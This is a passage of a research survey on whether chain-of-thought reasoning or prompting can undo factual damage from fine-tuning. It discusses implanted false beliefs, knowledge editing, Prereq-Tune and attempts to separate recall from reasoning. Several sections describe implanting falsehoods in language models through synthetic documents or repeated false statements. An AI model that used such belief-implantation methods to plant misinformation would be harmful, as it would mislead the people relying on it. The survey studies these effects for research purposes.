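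Slocum and colleagues tested longer reasoning on Qwen3-32B, with six false facts. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens

Every version told the model to question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently recovered the true fact. The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that.

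In one chain, the model's reasoning included the correct temperature, 350°F, as common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. Chains that favoured one version early seldom switched. A chain of thought can correct a false fact only if the model gives the evidence against it more weight than the evidence for it, and the training documents had supplied plenty of supporting evidence.

The exceptions were false claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Self-checking can therefore recover a true fact when much of the model's other knowledge supports it, though facts such as a record label or a birthplace have little such support.

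In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) later ran similar tests on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on throughout. They asked the model whether it was sure of its answer, then told it that authoritative sources disagreed. Models trained on documents about one false fact kept to it more often than a model trained to accept whatever fact the prompt supplied. Sutradhar and Roger didn't vary the length of the reasoning, but their results confirm that reasoning alone doesn't reliably remove a well-implanted falsehood.

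### Shallow changes are easier to undo

The result is different when training changes a single statement but not the related knowledge. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied methods that overwrite one fact in the weights, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. An edited Llama model would answer "Rome", then contradict itself and go back to "Paris".

The old fact came back in 4% to 29% of answers to direct questions, depending on the method. This was more common when the question named both cities and asked the model to say more about the tower. For one method, 47% of the edits failed at least one of the two tests. Writing more text can therefore bring back the old fact, although naming Paris in the question makes this more likely.

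Li and colleagues made an unedited Qwen model begin its answer with the false fact, and it went on to contradict that fact 95.6% of the time. When they added a story about how the fact had changed, the rate fell to 6.6%. This may explain why Slocum and colleagues' documents worked so well, since the documents also described a whole world in which the false fact made sense.

Something similar happens in models that process images. According to *CRANE* (2026), when a picture contradicts a newly supplied fact, the model's reasoning typically mentions the new fact and then rejects it in favour of the picture. This happens even when an editing method has stored the new fact correctly.

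Models can also retain true answers that they no longer write. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice tests.

The effect of fine-tuning also depended on how the training data presented a falsehood. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false outcomes of twelve news events. Some training data came from a model instructed to assert the false outcomes, and other data described a world in which those outcomes had really happened. Both kinds of data made the model state the falsehoods. But measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that training on the described world usually replaced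 the true fact, while training on plain assertions left the true fact more intact.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a way to recover such a hidden fact from a model's answers. They trained models on a thousand repetitions of false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then asked the models seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers.

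After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured the false capital over the true one 99.4% of the time. In the game, its answers led to the true capital in 88.4% of rounds and to the false one in 2.8%. A copy trained on true statements reached the true capital in 95.8% of rounds. Training had reversed the model's direct answer but had much less effect on its answers to indirect questions about the same fact.

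The model wrote no reasoning in this game, and the fixed rule combined its answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a chain of thought would find the true capital, because the chain may well begin with the sentence that training had changed. Other models did much worse. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reached the true capital in 34.4% of rounds, compared with 56.5% for its counterpart trained on true statements.

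Tian and Rizoiu then retrained models on the true capitals. This restored the direct answers but not all the choices in the game, so a correct direct answer doesn't prove the damage is gone.

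## Can stored knowledge be separated from reasoning?

In the game about capital cities, fine-tuning reversed a model's answer to a direct question but left much of the related knowledge usable. Gong and colleagues make a broader argument from their own results, that reasoning in a prompt can separate a model's behaviour from the changes fine-tuning made to its weights.

On a modest reading, a prompt changes how the model uses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself, so a good prompt can get around some errors that fine-tuning introduced. This works only if the fact is still in the weights and someone can write the prompt without knowing the answer. On a stronger reading, a model keeps its knowledge in one component and reasons with another, so training could damage one and spare the other. The modest claim doesn't depend on the stronger one, because even a model without separate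 parts may respond better to one prompt than to another.

### The altered-names experiment

The evidence for decoupling comes from the experiment with altered names described earlier. Gong and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could answer, inserted a dollar sign and an ampersand into the names, and kept the altered questions that the model then got wrong. When asked who Caitlin Thomas was married to, with her name altered, the model answered "Rio de Janeiro" instead of the poet Dylan Thomas.

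Each fine-tuned copy trained on 2,000 questions of one kind, plain or altered. The researchers tested it on the same kind, first directly and then with a prompt to clean the names and think again. The table gives accuracy in percent at the early stop. The original model's scores follow from how the researchers selected the questions:

| Copy of the model | Plain names, direct | Plain names, cleaning prompt | Altered names, direct | Altered names, cleaning prompt |
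|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Not reported | 0 | Not reported |
| Tuned on plain names | 83.1 | 86.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tuned on altered names | Not reported | Not reported | 44.7 | 84.1 |

At convergence, the prompt raised the copy tuned on altered names from 41.7% to 82.8% and the other copy from 82.8% to 87.6%.

The 39-point gain is large, but the prompt didn't recover missing or damaged facts. The model already had these facts stored under their plain names, and nobody showed that fine-tuning had erased them. Fine-tuning had even raised its accuracy on altered names from zero to 44.7%. The remaining difficulty was mostly in reading the altered names, and the prompt explained how they had been changed and how to change them back.

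No such instruction exists for an ordinary lost fact. If fine-tuning has led a model to place Milan in Greece, there is nothing in the question to clean up, because Milan is already spelled correctly. The altered questions also did not conflict with the model's existing knowledge, since their answers were the ones it already gave for the plain names. Training on them should therefore cause little of the interference that Kaplan and colleagues blame for most of the damage.

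The experiment supports the modest claim in one respect. The fine-tuned copy reached 82.8% after cleaning the names, so fifty epochs of training on altered names must have left the plain-name facts mostly usable. The most useful missing score is the original model's on altered names with the cleaning prompt. If that were also about 83%, the fine-tuning would have made no difference to the final result.

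### Teaching the facts before the skill

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Prereq-Tune, a method meant to separate knowledge from skill during training. It uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers can train on top of a frozen model and later remove.

They first train a knowledge adapter on the facts that the fine-tuning answers will require, using many paraphrases of statements such as "John Estes was born in 1987". They then freeze this adapter and train a skill adapter on the actual task. Because the model has already learned the facts in the training answers, it can produce them from its weights, and training no longer rewards plausible guesses. Before using the model, they remove the knowledge adapter. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the change is

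$$\underbrace{\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{knowledge}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}}}_{\text{while training the skill}} \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}}_{\text{in use}}$$

The training facts don't have to be true. For biographies, Liu and colleagues invented people and trained five knowledge adapters with different facts about each person. One adapter might contain only a birth year and another only a birthplace. The request stayed the same, but the correct biography depended on which knowledge adapter was in place, so the skill adapter had to learn to use whatever facts the weights contained.

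The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, in percent. HotpotQA questions require more than one fact, either to compare two things (who was born first?) or to get from one fact to the next (in which county is the village where a certain album was recorded?):

| Training method | Correct claims in biographies | PopQA | HotpotQA, comparing | HotpotQA, linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
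| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 26.0 |
| Only known facts or popular people | 41.2 | 45.3 | 59.5 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts | 15.4 | 45.0 | 52.0 | 10.3 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3 | 47.9 | 65.0 | 26.2 |

The biography scores are the best evidence for Prereq-Tune. Ordinary fine-tuning on data about invented people cut accuracy by more than half, but the same data raised accuracy when the model learned the facts first. The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the run without that first stage used settings chosen for Prereq-Tune. Biographies also became shorter, from 20.8 claims to 16.0, though Prereq-Tune still scored higher than models that made similar numbers of claims. On PopQA, the gain was only 1.5 points.

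Liu and colleagues also checked whether the skill adapter used the knowledge stored in the weights. They trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about invented people. For example, one learned that Mira Telka was an astrophysicist and the other that she was an architect. With the same skill adapter, about 95% of the model's answers matched the knowledge adapter in place. The skill adapter had also learned almost none of the facts in its training data. Without the knowledge adapter, the model correctly answered 4.0% of questions about those facts, compared with 3.9% for a model never trained on them and 58.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on them.

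This separation is impressive but incomplete. If the skill were fully independent of the facts used to teach it, real and invented training facts should work about equally well. They did for biographies, but not on HotpotQA. There, Prereq-Tune scored 58.0% on comparison questions and 20.9% on linking questions when trained only on invented facts, and 65.0% and 26.2% when the training data included real ones.

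Although the HotpotQA training answers included written reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts still cut accuracy on linking questions from 26.0% to 10.3%. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that written steps don't protect a model from unfamiliar training facts. Prereq-Tune avoids much of that harm, but it separates knowledge from abilities only in what developers add to a model. The model's older knowledge and abilities remain together in its original weights.

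### Leaving unfamiliar facts out

A more direct approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers. Becker and colleagues, whose main results came up earlier, compared four ways of doing this with 3,468 general requests and answers. These are the results when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
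|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| The model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 |
| The model's own answers, limited to claims that Wikipedia supports | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 |
| Original answers without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Original answers without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

The method in the last row tests each claim with five questions and samples two answers to each question. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a correct answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. This gave the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused half the requests and made about half as many supported claims as before.

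Removing improbable claims looks more useful for someone who wants a biography. The number of supported claims hardly changed, while the number of unsupported ones fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. Training on the model's own answers didn't help, probably because those answers already contained errors.

Their separate experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers. When all the claims were known, evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies. When half were known and half unfamiliar, the figure was 39.5%, hardly better than the 39.1% with only unfamiliar claims.

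### Better training or a better prompt

These methods change how the model is trained, as do self-distillation, attention-only training and KnownPatch. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues compare their methods with changing the prompt on the same model, so their results can't show whether a developer could get the same benefit without retraining.

The controlled comparison by Gong and colleagues allows a rough version of that test. It includes models trained on better data (known-tuned) with direct prompting, and models trained on worse data (unknown-tuned) with chain-of-thought prompting. With those prompts, the unknown-tuned models scored on average half a point lower than the known-tuned models on EntityQuestions and 1.2 points higher on PopQA. The largest shortfall was for Mistral Instruct at convergence on EntityQuestions, where the unknown-tuned model scored 30.1% and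 the known-tuned model scored 34.5%.

On short factual questions, a reasoning prompt helped about as much as choosing familiar training facts. The comparison slightly favours prompting, because the researchers chose the prompts that worked best for the models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts. Combining the two methods usually gave the highest score, so developers who can control the training data still have a reason to do so.

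### Splitting an answer into recall and adjustment

Some studies try to measure knowledge and reasoning separately while a model answers. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two modes. In the fast mode, a model had to reply with a single letter. In the slow mode, it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers treat accuracy in the fast mode as a measure of knowledge retrieval and the change in the slow mode as "reasoning adjustment":

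$$A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}} = r_c\,(1 - A_{\text{fast}}) - r_o\,A_{\text{fast}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of wrong fast answers that reasoning corrects, and $r_o$ is the share of right ones that it makes wrong. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 60.3% of MMLU questions correctly in the fast mode. Reasoning corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers, which added 15.9 points, but made 17.3% of its right answers wrong, which subtracted 10.4. The net gain was about 5 points.

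Larger models were better mainly at keeping correct answers. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters changed 52.6% of correct answers to wrong ones, while one with 70 billion changed only 7.2%. The share of wrong answers corrected rose less, from 29.4% to 38.1%. Picking a new letter at random would correct 25% of errors, so many of the smallest model's corrections may have been luck.

The benefit also depended strongly on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. It lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang, Gao and Wu suggest that errors in such subjects come from missing knowledge, and that reasoning mostly adds noise because it can't supply that knowledge.

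The formula is sound, but its labels are questionable because it separates answers by whether the model wrote anything first, not by whether it used recall or inference. If a model remembers a name only after writing about related people, the method counts the success as reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* found that this happens in practice. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of simple factual questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.0% to 12.0%. Multiple choice hides some of this effect, because the model only has to recognise the correct answer.

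*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the written steps in each chain of thought in two ways. One score is the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks. The other, information gain, is the average amount by which a step reduces a separate model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning on medical data raised the factual score from 49.7 to 63.4 but lowered information gain from 0.39 to 0.22. Fine-tuning also added redundant steps, which may explain part of the drop because information gain is averaged over all steps.

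The two scores measure different things, because a step can be true but irrelevant, or false but still lead towards the right answer. But neither isolates inference, because a remembered fact that makes the answer more obvious counts as information gain even if the model deduces nothing from it.

A chain can also contain mostly correct facts and still end in a wrong answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) measured the accuracy of the facts in the steps and their coverage of the necessary facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.7% for accuracy and 82.9% for coverage when it answered wrongly, and 99.3% and 92.5% when it answered correctly. Some of these errors probably came from using the facts badly, but a single missing fact can also lead to a wrong answer.

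### Looking for separate parts

The stronger claim, that knowledge and reasoning are separate components, needs evidence from inside the model. Yang, Gao and Wu found that a model's lower layers behaved similarly in the fast and slow modes, while its higher layers behaved differently. They conclude that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the model also processes and produces different text in the two modes, and that alone might explain the pattern.

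Disabling parts of a model is a better test. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) identified components of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that were more active during recall or during reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling the same number of random components changed both by about 2%.

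The pattern fits the stronger claim, but the test had only 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. Most of the recall also survived, which wouldn't happen if the researchers had removed a self-contained store of facts. Fartale and colleagues place recall in the early layers and reasoning in the late ones, but their list of consistently specialised layers includes recall layers as late as layer 25 of 28 and reasoning layers at 1, 2 and 18.

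*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that features in a model's internal activity control whether it reasons or relies on memory. However, the paper uses "memorization" to mean reasoning that fails to generalise, so its result provides little evidence about recalling facts such as a birthplace. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues that knowledge and reasoning are intertwined in current models and proposes separating them by moving knowledge into an external memory. Current evidence favours partial specialisation over separate components.

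### Is each reasoning step another act of recall?

Even the modest claim faces the objection that the intermediate facts in a chain also come from the weights that fine-tuning changed. In the earlier example, a model that has lost the link between Milan and Italy finds the answer through Lombardy, but both facts about Lombardy come from those same weights. The chain therefore relies on more of the model's knowledge, as factual priming does, rather than bypassing it.

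The best reply is that recalling facts and combining them are still different operations. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval as producing stored information with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving something from it through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. The paper treats these as two ends of a continuum, since most tasks involve both. On this definition, the model retrieves the facts that Milan is in Lombardy and that Lombardy is in Italy, but reasons when it combines them to conclude that Milan is in Italy. That can work even if the model can no longer recall directly that Milan is in Italy.

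Whether it does work depends on the condition of the other facts. Suppose the model recalls the direct fact with probability *p* and each of the two intermediate facts with probability *q*, independently of each other. The chain is more reliable only if

$$q^2 > p$$

If *p* is 0.5, *q* must be above 0.71 for the chain to do better than the direct question. If fine-tuning has damaged all three facts equally, so that *p* and *q* are the same, the chain does worse. But the damage is usually uneven, and fine-tuning tends to damage the facts a model recalls less reliably first. A model might still recall where Lombardy is after it can no longer recall the location of a small town there.

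This reply doesn't cover facts that a model can rarely derive from others, such as a person's spouse or record label. Most of the questions in the controlled comparison were about such facts. A prompt may still make them easier to recall, but "decoupling knowledge from reasoning" is then a misleading name for the effect. Researchers could check how much inference was involved by sorting the corrected answers by whether the facts in the chain implied the answer or were merely related to it.
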